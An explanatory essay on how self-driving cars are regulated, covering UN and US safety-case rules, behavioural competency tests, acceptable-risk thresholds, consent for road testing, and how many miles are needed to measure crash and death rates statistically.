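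Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the agreement's 62 parties (more than a fifth) object within six months of 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified them of it. That is unlikely, because the countries that voted in June supported it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The global technical regulation has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries are expected to start that process after the vote and to explain in writing if they cannot finish it. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text. American standards must be specific and objective, and it is hard to see how two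 laboratories could measure whether a safety case's argument is persuasive.

Some newer systems may not suit safety cases either. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. The Columbus engineers could test separately whether the ADS recognised the lamps and whether it applied the right traffic rule. An end-to-end model may have no separate part that does either, so engineers could only check whether the car stopped. Japan also noted that it can be difficult to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

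### A safety case that nobody has to read

The main American proposal for safety cases is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390). Representative Bob Latta introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Under the bill as introduced, anyone selling an ADS or a car equipped with one would first have to develop a safety case. The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, its hazard analyses and the criteria it used to judge the results. It would also have to explain how the car meets a list of competencies, including responding to school buses and emergency vehicles and obeying state and local traffic laws. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn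 the requirement into a federal standard.

However, manufacturers would have to give NHTSA their safety cases only on request. They would certify that a case existed, much as they now certify that their brakes comply, and could start selling before any official had read it. In its comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A drug company, by contrast, must submit its data and wait for the FDA's decision.

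The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of an ADS if the manufacturer had developed a safety case for it, even if no regulator had read the safety case. People could still sue for damages.

Not requiring every company to submit its case has some merit. The bill calls for a safety case for each version of an ADS, and developers update their software often. If NHTSA lacked the staff to review each one, unread cases would protect nobody, and companies could present the agency's silence as approval. Under the bill, NHTSA could concentrate on the cases that worried it and demand to see one after a crash. But it would then often read a case only after the crash that the case was supposed to rule out. Requiring companies to submit a case before they first carry passengers without a driver, or enter a new city, would be easier to manage than reviewing every update.

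The bill lets NHTSA prescribe "objective content requirements", so the agency could penalise a company for leaving out a hazard analysis. It would be harder to penalise a company for a poor analysis, because reasonable experts might disagree about how poor it was.

### Driving tests with a pass mark

NHTSA has also planned tests of behavioural competencies, in which a car would pass or fail specific driving tasks. It scheduled an advance notice of a rule on these tests (2127-AM99 in the federal regulatory agenda) for October 2026. An advance notice only invites comments on an idea, and NHTSA would still have to publish a proposal, consult again and issue a final rule. Separately, on 31 July 2026, the agency opened a consultation on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, management systems and competencies. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

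To test how a car responds to a school bus, an examiner might put a bus on a track with its lights flashing and have the car approach at three set speeds. The car would pass if it stopped at least ten feet away each time and stayed there. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get the same result, so this kind of test suits American law much better than an argument does. The examiner would not need to trust the company or understand its software.

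But a company that knows the test in advance can make sure its car passes. If NHTSA's test did not specify LED lamps, a car that could not see them might pass every time. A safety case at least requires the company to ask what the test leaves out. The two methods can also work together, because a pass on NHTSA's track would be good evidence for the claim about stopping distance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that independent examiners run two kinds of test. One resembles a driving test for people. Examiners test each skill, such as following another car or reacting when one cuts in, in several increasingly difficult scenarios and record whether the self-driving car crashes. The test includes ordinary situations because, according to a study cited in the paper, more than 90 percent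 of crashes involving automated vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous manoeuvres beforehand.

The other test places the ADS in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash. Dangerous events are so rare that an ordinary simulation would spend most of its time on uneventful driving, so the researchers make them more frequent and correct for this afterwards. For example, if reckless cut-ins happen 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, a crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The test estimates the crash rate before exposing the public to any risk, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the simulated drivers react faster than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

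### How Waymo builds its case

In 2023 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo published *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, one of the fullest accounts of how a company builds a safety case. Waymo's top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company groups hazards by source. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's components, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as moving off too early from behind a school bus. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic.

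For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria that the system must meet before release. Its reviewers then work down from the top claim, checking whether meeting all the criteria would justify it, and up from the evidence, checking whether each test measured what it was meant to measure. The LED problem would come up in the second check, because the criterion for recognising buses was sensible but the recordings were a poor way to test it. Waymo also expects to revise its case as the software and the service change.

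Liu and colleagues object that this approach evaluates the ADS's subsystems individually, whereas an outside examiner should evaluate the car as a whole. Two parts that work well alone can still work badly together. But dividing the system makes it easier to find out why something went wrong, and Waymo can also test the complete car.

A larger limitation is that Waymo has published its method but not the full safety case. Liu and colleagues note that most details of companies' testing protocols are not public. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo's method is sensible, but they mostly have to trust the company about the results.

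### Looking for confirmation

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the plane over the preceding years, and a competent search for fire hazards should have found the danger.

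The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the plane's main dangers. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished although it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and over 30 percent unclassified.

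Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself encourages such failures. People who set out to show that something is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them and explain away the rest. An engineer who has to prove that a car stops for school buses will collect recordings of it stopping, and is less likely to ask about the bus's lamps than an engineer who has to make the car fail. Leveson therefore preferred analyses that assume the system is dangerous and look for ways it could hurt someone.

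UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case, and the UN rules require an official one. The American bill would not require manufacturers to have an independent assessor. An independent assessor helps only if it has enough time, expertise and access to the evidence, and does not depend on the goodwill of the company it is assessing. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported signing off the work without properly reading the reports.

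Another reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that engineers should list the reasons to doubt each claim and gain confidence only by eliminating them. In the Columbus example, a reviewer would see four doubts about school buses and ask what the company had done about each. More recordings from old buses would not remove the doubt about LEDs. This makes selective evidence easier to spot, but it works only for doubts somebody has thought of. A company could also pay a separate team for each serious defeater the team found, so that at least some of its engineers had an incentive to look for flaws in the case.

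Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind everyone what they were for.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A company can make a safety case before its cars have carried anyone, when they have no crash record. The case can also address disasters too rare to show up in crash statistics. If a fleet passed one stopped school bus a week, years might go by before it hit a child, and its crash rate could look excellent during that time. The Nimrod's long service was misleading in the same way.

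A safety case can also explain why a system is safe, which helps a company decide which tests to repeat when something changes. If the Columbus company replaced its cameras, it would need to repeat its lamp-recognition tests but perhaps not its brake tests. It could not work this out from a low crash rate.

A crash rate includes the effects of hazards that the company's engineers never considered. Suppose the company's cars brake so abruptly that drivers behind keep running into them. If the engineers missed this, every claim in the safety case about other hazards could be true while people were still getting hurt, but the crash rate would rise. Crash rates can also show whether the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, while a company can argue that a risk is reasonable without making that comparison.

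Monitoring cars in service can test the claims in a safety case as well as the overall crash rate. The European Commission gave the UN drafting group results from a study of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One simple measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Regulators could use measures like this to find problems before there were enough injuries to count. A single recording of a car driving past a stopped school bus would not change the crash rate if nobody was hit, but it would be enough reason to re-examine the claim that the car stops for school buses.

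## How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

The Columbus company had to define "unreasonable" risk before it could claim that its cars posed none. Similarly, if a regulator relies on crash rates, somebody must decide how low the rate has to be and whether it matters who gets hurt. Officials and engineers mainly use three thresholds, and a fleet can meet one but fail another.

### Three thresholds

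Most safety cases use "absence of unreasonable risk" as their standard. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare its definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", but does not specify how much risk that is. In practice, carmakers call a vehicle safe once they consider the risk from each hazard reasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding them up, but lets whoever writes the safety case decide what total is acceptable.

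NHTSA also tends to look at one problem at a time. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, and the recall did not depend on whether the same software prevented crashes elsewhere.

Positive risk balance means that a system causes less harm overall than the driving it replaces. The idea comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which advised the German transport minister. It wrote that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This was not the commission's only test, since it also put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations and wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

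Britain judges self-driving cars against a better-than-average human driver. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. In judging safety, the minister must consult a Statement of Safety Principles, which has two aims under the Act. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer than they would be without them. A country could achieve one aim without the other. For example, if driverless taxis were as safe as careful drivers but took most of their passengers from buses, which are much safer than cars, more people might die.

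British law already holds people to the standard of a competent and careful driver, and anyone who drives worse than that can be charged with careless driving. But the standard describes conduct, and no police force records how far competent and careful drivers travel between crashes.

The statement is not yet in force. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The department plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The text was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles in late November, Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. Both Houses must approve the statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Until then, companies can run only trials and small driverless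 pilots.

In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department proposes requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. It argues that this standard is already above average, because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requiring more than the UN regulation does would delay the cars and their benefits.

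The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce statistically significant results soon, and collision figures would arrive only after the minister had made the decision. Officials would instead assess the cars' behaviour against ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and following the Highway Code. They assume that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them, which is a less reliable assumption for software than for a person taking a driving test.

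### One fleet, several verdicts

Suppose a million people live in a region where human drivers cover 7.4 billion miles a year. At roughly the American rate of one death per 74 million miles, 100 people die on the roads each year. Suppose 80 of them are in vehicles and 20 are on foot, and that 35 of the 100 would have lived if every driver had been sober, attentive and law-abiding. With only careful and competent drivers, there would still be 65 deaths.

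Now a company's driverless cars replace all the human drivers. In the first year 50 people die, half as many as before, but the number of pedestrians killed doubles. The company then updates the software so that the cars swerve sooner to avoid anyone who might step into the road. Far fewer pedestrians die, but more cars hit trees or oncoming traffic.

| Deaths per year | Average human drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Fleet at launch | Fleet after the update |
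|---|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 80 | 52 | 10 | 63 |
| On foot | 20 | 13 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 50 | 75 |

At launch the fleet has a positive risk balance. It also does better in total than careful and competent drivers, but kills three times as many pedestrians as they would. The British Act does not specify whether the minister should compare totals or go group by group. The draft statement would count against the fleet, because one of its principles is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

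Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on why the pedestrians died. Suppose 30 of the 40 died at night because the software reacted late to people away from marked crossings, and an infrared camera would have saved most of them. American regulators consider how useful a product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a better design is feasible. They could order a recall over the missing camera even though total deaths had halved.

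Judging each hazard separately can also be too lenient. If the company had listed 300 hazards and accepted up to 0.4 deaths a year from each, the fleet could have stayed within every limit and still killed 120 people a year, more than the human drivers did.

After the update, the fleet still has a positive risk balance, and neither group is worse off than it was with human drivers. But the fleet kills 25 more people than it did at launch, and more than careful and competent drivers would. A regulator who counted only deaths would reject the update, while one who refused to let any group become worse off would insist on it.

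### The objection to net risk as the only test

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. The example is deliberately extreme, but it is hard to imagine a city keeping such a fleet on the road. They worry more generally about moving risk onto people who are already vulnerable, including children, road workers and people with disabilities.

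Koopman and Widen also object that a good average safety record can excuse negligence. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a marked crossing. A human driver who did that could not escape conviction by pointing to 40 years without a crash. They write that someone who saves a thousand lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard of care as a person and to make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

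Counting only the crashes for which a fleet is legally to blame can miss harm it causes. If a fleet's abrupt braking doubled the number of rear-end crashes, the law would usually blame the drivers behind. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes overall.

A net improvement in safety may come from the newer car rather than the computer's driving. Suppose people driving a mix of ageing cars cause 100 deaths. In new cars with automatic emergency braking they would cause 80, and an automated driving system in the same new cars causes 90. The company can truthfully advertise a 10 percent improvement, even though its software causes 12.5 percent more deaths than people would in the same cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of emergency braking offsets the software's mistakes. They cite an analysis in which the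 researcher Noah Goodall estimated that early adopters of a driver-assistance feature had 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off.

The obvious reply is that if a regulator bans the fleet at launch and human drivers return, 50 more people die each year. Nobody can name the 70 vehicle occupants the fleet would have saved, but they matter as much as the 20 additional pedestrians it would have killed. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that self-driving cars should be allowed on the road once they are somewhat safer than human drivers, without waiting until they are nearly perfect. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving likewise thought that introducing automated cars might be ethically required if they could prevent enough harm.

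This is a strong argument against banning the fleet, but regulators usually have other options. They could let the cars operate on condition that the company fits infrared cameras within six months, or restrict them to daytime until it does. When such options exist, the lives saved in vehicles don't justify the avoidable pedestrian deaths. The choice is hard only when nobody can protect pedestrians without causing more deaths elsewhere, as with the swerving update.

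The negligence objection is stronger as an argument about liability than as one about approval. A court can make the company pay for the death at the red light while the regulator lets the fleet keep operating, just as a hospital can stay open after losing a malpractice case. This gives the victim's family a remedy without giving up the lives the fleet saves. This arrangement works less well if the company knows that its software runs red lights and leaves it unchanged, because every car repeats the same negligence. The British Act lets the minister respond by suspending the authorisation after a single traffic infraction by an authorised vehicle.

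Koopman and Widen also answer the reply on practical grounds. They expect the public to turn against the technology if companies defend shocking crashes by pointing to average safety, and the lives it could have saved would then be lost anyway. They cite a survey study by Peng Liu and two colleagues, which suggested that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. People may become less demanding once they have used the cars, so a survey is a poor basis for a legal limit.

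### The passenger and the pedestrian

Drug regulators also accept harm in exchange for a larger benefit, but the patient who risks the harm is usually the one who stands to benefit. Trials require informed consent, which means that researchers must explain the known risks and the alternatives, and the patient can refuse or leave at any time. A passenger in a driverless taxi is in a roughly similar position because they chose the ride, although few passengers know much about the risk. Pedestrians are exposed to the risk without getting a ride or being asked for their consent.

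In the invented region, the average resident's risk of dying on the road falls from 100 in a million a year to 50 in a million when the fleet arrives. If everyone rode and walked the average amount, everyone would be safer and have good reason to agree to the fleet. But the risk doubles, from 20 in a million to 40, for a resident who walks that much and never gets into a car. Many of those residents might be children or people who can't afford the fare. The net figure for the region doesn't show that they bear more risk so that other people can be safer.

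How much protection each group of road users should have is disputed. According to Koopman and Widen, a European Commission expert group wanted no category of road user to face a greater risk than before. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues add in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that cars may have to drive differently around pedestrians and cyclists to protect them as well as other road users. The British draft is looser because it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk, and it doesn't define the word. If total deaths halved while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 21, the fleet would break the European rule but might satisfy the British one.

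A ban on any increase in risk would be hard to apply to small groups. A regulator who compared the risk to cyclists, wheelchair users, road workers and dozens of other groups would find that some appeared worse off just by chance, as happens with side effects in drug trials. It would make more sense to name a few vulnerable groups in advance and set a margin for each.

### Is a road test an experiment on people?

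Some critics conclude that testing driverless cars on public roads is unethical research. They argue that the tests are experiments that expose other road users to risk, and that researchers may not do this without those people's consent, which nobody has obtained. Bonnefon and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend that experiments with new technology not endanger road users' lives.

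Road testing looks like an experiment because the company doesn't know how the car will perform, records everything and changes the design in response. Ordinary driving involves some of the same uncertainty, since learners practise among strangers and carmakers study how new models perform. But we know that people can learn to drive, whereas the company is finding out whether its system can do the job at all. American research rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company could argue that it is only improving its own product. That distinction may matter legally, but it doesn't change the risk to pedestrians.

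Any car endangers pedestrians, so the claim about risk depends on whether the test car is more dangerous than the car that would otherwise be there. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from marked crossings, Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, and the human supervisor was not watching the road. That test clearly added risk. A well-supervised test on a quiet road might add very little, and a mature system might reduce the risk. Early in testing, nobody can be sure whether a system adds or reduces risk, and the company is testing partly to find out.

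The argument's weakest claim is that consent is always necessary. No one asks pedestrians for their consent before a seventeen-year-old takes a first driving lesson. Legislatures set the rules for traffic, and people accept some danger from one another because nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel.

Even medical research does not always require individual consent. In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, often because they can't treat one person without affecting the rest. In a trial published in 2013, Susan Huang and colleagues assigned 43 American hospitals to different ways of preventing infections in intensive care. An ethics board waived the consent requirement for some 74,000 patients. Some hospitals screened patients and isolated carriers of a resistant bacterium, while others washed every patient with antiseptic, which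 cut bloodstream infections by 44 percent.

American rules allow a waiver of consent if the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, if the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare, and if the research poses no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk people meet in daily life. Road tests fit the first condition well, because a company can't collect signatures from everyone who might cross the street. Crossing the street is also a standard example of an everyday risk, but a test car poses minimal risk only if it is about as safe as ordinary traffic. An argument for waiving consent on these grounds therefore assumes much of what the test is supposed to find out.

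Research on emergency treatments offers another precedent, because unconscious patients can't consent. Since 1996 the FDA has let researchers enrol such patients without consent, provided that existing treatments are unsatisfactory, the patient might benefit directly, and the researchers first consult the local community and publicise the trial. In one American trial of a blood substitute, people who objected could wear a bracelet telling ambulance crews not to enrol them. A city could also consult residents about a road test and publicise it, but pedestrians couldn't opt out by wearing a bracelet, and they might not benefit directly from the test.

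Like cars, and unlike most drugs, vaccines affect people who never take them. They usually protect those people by slowing the spread of disease, but the oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can pass to others and, very rarely, paralyse them. The United States used it for decades and saw about eight cases of paralysis a year. Some were in people who had only been near a vaccinated child and had never been asked for their consent. Officials accepted the risk because the vaccine was protecting the public from polio. In 2000, long after the disease had stopped spreading in the country, the United States switched entirely to an injected vaccine that cannot cause polio. The risk from the oral vaccine had not changed, but it had become unreasonable because the benefit had shrunk and an alternative existed.

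Other road users have not consented individually. A vote in Parliament on the Statement of Safety Principles would be a form of collective consent, though a majority of drivers and passengers could use it to impose a risk on people who mostly walk. A local vote would give the people near the cars more say, but the American bill would stop states from banning a system whose manufacturer had prepared a safety case.

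The argument therefore does not show that every road test is wrong, but medical researchers who skip consent must accept other protections instead. An independent committee weighs the risk to participants beforehand, and in a large trial a monitoring board can recommend stopping it. A transport agency may require a permit for a road test, but usually no one independent of the company is specifically assigned to weigh the risk to bystanders.

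### Can there be equipoise for a fleet?

Equipoise is uncertainty about which of two options is better. Doctors who randomly assign patients to treatments need it, because otherwise they would knowingly give some patients the worse one. Doctors often have a hunch about which treatment is better, so the ethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987 that the uncertainty should exist among experts as a group. On that view, equipoise can exist even if a company believes its cars are safer than human drivers, as long as well-informed outsiders still disagree about it.

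That condition might hold only for a while. Experts have good reason to think that an untried system drives worse than a person, which is why early tests need a supervisor in the car. If the system improves, they may honestly disagree for a time about which drives better, and later most may think the system does. A major software update or a move to a snowy city could make them uncertain again, or give them reason to expect the system to drive worse.

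Whether experts are uncertain also depends on what the ADS is compared with. Researchers are normally expected to test a new drug against the best proven treatment, where one exists. For the company with the risk subsidy, the equivalent would be a person driving the same new car with emergency braking. Experts might be confident that the ADS is safer than the average car on the road and equally confident that it is less safe than that person.

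Fleets also have a problem that most drug trials don't, because they can benefit one group of people and harm another. In the invented region, experts might have been quite uncertain before launch about the effect on either group. After a year they would know that the cars were much safer for people in vehicles but more dangerous for pedestrians. If the true rate were still 20 pedestrian deaths a year, 40 or more would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 years. If a drug helped men and harmed women, a monitoring board could stop giving it to women. The company can't remove the risk to pedestrians by withdrawing its cars from a street without also taking them away from passengers there, but it can keep the cars to motorways, where almost nobody walks.

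## How many miles it takes to measure a rate of harm

In the invented region, one year was enough to show that the fleet was more dangerous to pedestrians, because its cars drove 7.4 billion miles. Real fleets are much smaller. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to an insurance paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, and a fleet could easily cause more or fewer by luck. Regulators can judge conventional cars by crash rates because they have decades of data. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) estimated that automated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions, before their crash rates were meaningful.

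The American road death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one death per 91 million miles, down from 1.34 per 100 million in 2022, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the first half of the year is usually safer, so the full-year 2025 figure is better to use.

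### The rule of three

Suppose that every mile carries the same tiny chance of a death, *λ*, and that a death on one mile does not affect the chance of a death on another. Over *n* miles the expected number of deaths is *μ* = *λn*, and the chance of exactly *k* deaths is

exp(−*μ*) × *μ*ᵏ / *k*!

where exp(−*μ*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*μ*. This is the Poisson model. It is only approximately right for cars, since one crash can kill several people and a software update can change *λ*.

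A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause an average of one death every 91 million miles. It would have a 37 percent chance of causing none over that distance, so driving that far without a death is weak evidence of safety.

A clean record becomes more convincing as the miles add up. If the true rate is *λ* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is exp(−*λn*), which falls to 5 percent when *λn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. By the same rule, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a fatal reaction, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

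The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2025 death rate, the distance is 272 million miles.

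The minimum is 272 million miles without a death, and many fleets safer than human drivers would fail that test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22 percent chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74 percent chance. After a single death, a fleet would need 431 million miles in total to support the same claim.

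The number of miles needed also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 death rate was 0.57 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. A fleet would need 526 million miles without a death to show that it matches Massachusetts drivers, but only 188 million to show that it matches those in New Mexico. If a regulator in Massachusetts used the national rate instead, it could accept a fleet almost twice as deadly as local drivers.

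### Why proving an improvement takes billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20 percent, and how far to show that it was safer than human drivers if its true rate was 20 percent lower than theirs. They did the same calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
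|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is safer, if its true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last two rows are much larger because the study now has to distinguish one number of deaths from another. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would cause about 43. But a Poisson count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, which is between 6 and 7 for an average of 43. The gap of 11 deaths is just large enough to be statistically significant if the fleet causes exactly its average number of deaths. About half the time it will cause more, and the study would then fail to detect a real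 improvement. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80 percent takes the 11 billion miles in the table.

Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. If the fleet were 5 percent safer instead of 20, the gap would be a quarter of the size, and the distance needed would rise to 215 billion miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly three and a half weeks of driving for the whole country.

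### A drug-style margin for deaths

Kalra and Paddock mention that a regulator could use a non-inferiority test instead, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs. A diabetes trial needed 611 events to rule out a 30 percent increase in harm to the heart.

A fleet would need only a quarter as many. The diabetes trials had to estimate two uncertain rates, one for each group. If the human death rate is treated as known, only the fleet's rate is uncertain, and the standard error of its logarithm is 1/√*d* instead of 2/√*d*. The number of deaths needed is then

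*d* = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 1.3)² ≈ 153.

At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have to drive 13.9 billion miles to record 153 deaths. At 1.2, close to the 2024 rate, it would have to drive about 13 billion, so the test requires more miles as human drivers get safer.

Treating the human rate as known is reasonable for the whole country, which had more than 36,000 traffic deaths in 2025, but less so for a single city. If 40 people die in crashes there in a year, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about 16 percent, and the self-driving fleet may not use the streets where most of them died.

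A fleet that is much safer than human drivers can pass sooner, because its true rate is further below the limit. The formula is less accurate for small numbers of deaths, so the figures below come from summing the Poisson probabilities directly. The direct calculation also reduces the first distance somewhat. Each fleet has at least a 90 percent chance of passing.

| Fleet's true death rate | Miles needed | Deaths human drivers would cause | Most deaths the fleet may cause |
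|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 12.3 billion | 135 | 150 |
| 20 percent lower | 4.1 billion | 45 | 43 |
| 50 percent lower | 1.4 billion | 15 | 11 |
| 80 percent lower | 0.6 billion | 7 | 3 |
| Zero | 0.26 billion | 3 | 0 |

The company has to choose the distance without knowing which row describes its cars. Suppose it expects to halve the death rate and plans a test of 1.4 billion miles. If its cars are only 20 percent safer, they will fail more than half the time, even though they are saving lives. Failing the test would therefore not show a regulator that the cars are dangerous.

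These numbers also bear on two opposing arguments in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon argues that researchers stop a trial when a treatment is working overwhelmingly well, and that driverless cars have reached that point. The co-author of a book on automated driving replies that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. But monitoring boards compare deaths between groups, and patients die in many successful trials. Only about two deaths would be expected in 200 million miles, too few for a board to stop a trial for overwhelming benefit on deaths alone, so the neurosurgeon's case has to rest on more common harms.

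### Counting something more common

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures. A fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive about 199 million miles to rule out a reported injury rate 30 percent above the human rate, and a large operator can drive that far.

Insurance claims give results sooner still. Jang cites a study that found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 25, so Waymo had 92 percent fewer. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only 0.3 deaths over that distance. However, the study counted liability claims, so it would miss most of the rear-end crashes that a fleet's abrupt braking caused.

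Reported crashes are also a poor basis for comparison if self-driving companies and human drivers report differently. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but perhaps 382 in all. A company that reported every crash would therefore look about twice as dangerous as human drivers even if its cars were equally safe.

Counting airbag deployments avoids some of this problem, because the car records them whether or not anyone calls the police. But different models deploy their airbags in different circumstances. Hitting a pedestrian often does not set them off, so the invented fleet might have had a very low rate of airbag deployments in the year it doubled pedestrian deaths.

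Near misses are more common than any of these, but harder to define. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, counted an event as risky whenever another road user was within ten feet and getting closer, which also happens harmlessly in every queue at a red light. They used this measure to choose where and when to test next, starting with safer routes and times. In an experiment with recorded driving data, their method needed 100 test drives, while random selection would have needed 564.

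To predict crashes from near misses, a regulator has to know what share of near misses end in a crash. That share may differ between software and people. An ADS that reacts quickly might follow other cars closely without much danger. If an ADS fails to notice a pedestrian, it will not brake, so a count of emergency stops would miss that failure.

### Making danger more frequent in simulation

The simulated traffic test that Liu and colleagues propose can greatly reduce the miles needed by making dangerous events more frequent. Suppose another driver cuts in recklessly once every 100,000 miles, and the ADS crashes in one of every 50 such encounters. It will then crash this way once every 5 million miles, and an ordinary simulation would need 500 million miles to produce 100 such crashes.

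If the simulator makes the cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent, 100 crashes will occur in 500,000 miles. Correcting for the extra cut-ins still gives an estimate of one crash per 5 million miles, with a thousandth of the driving. This method, called importance sampling, weights each simulated event by its probability on real roads divided by its probability in the simulation.

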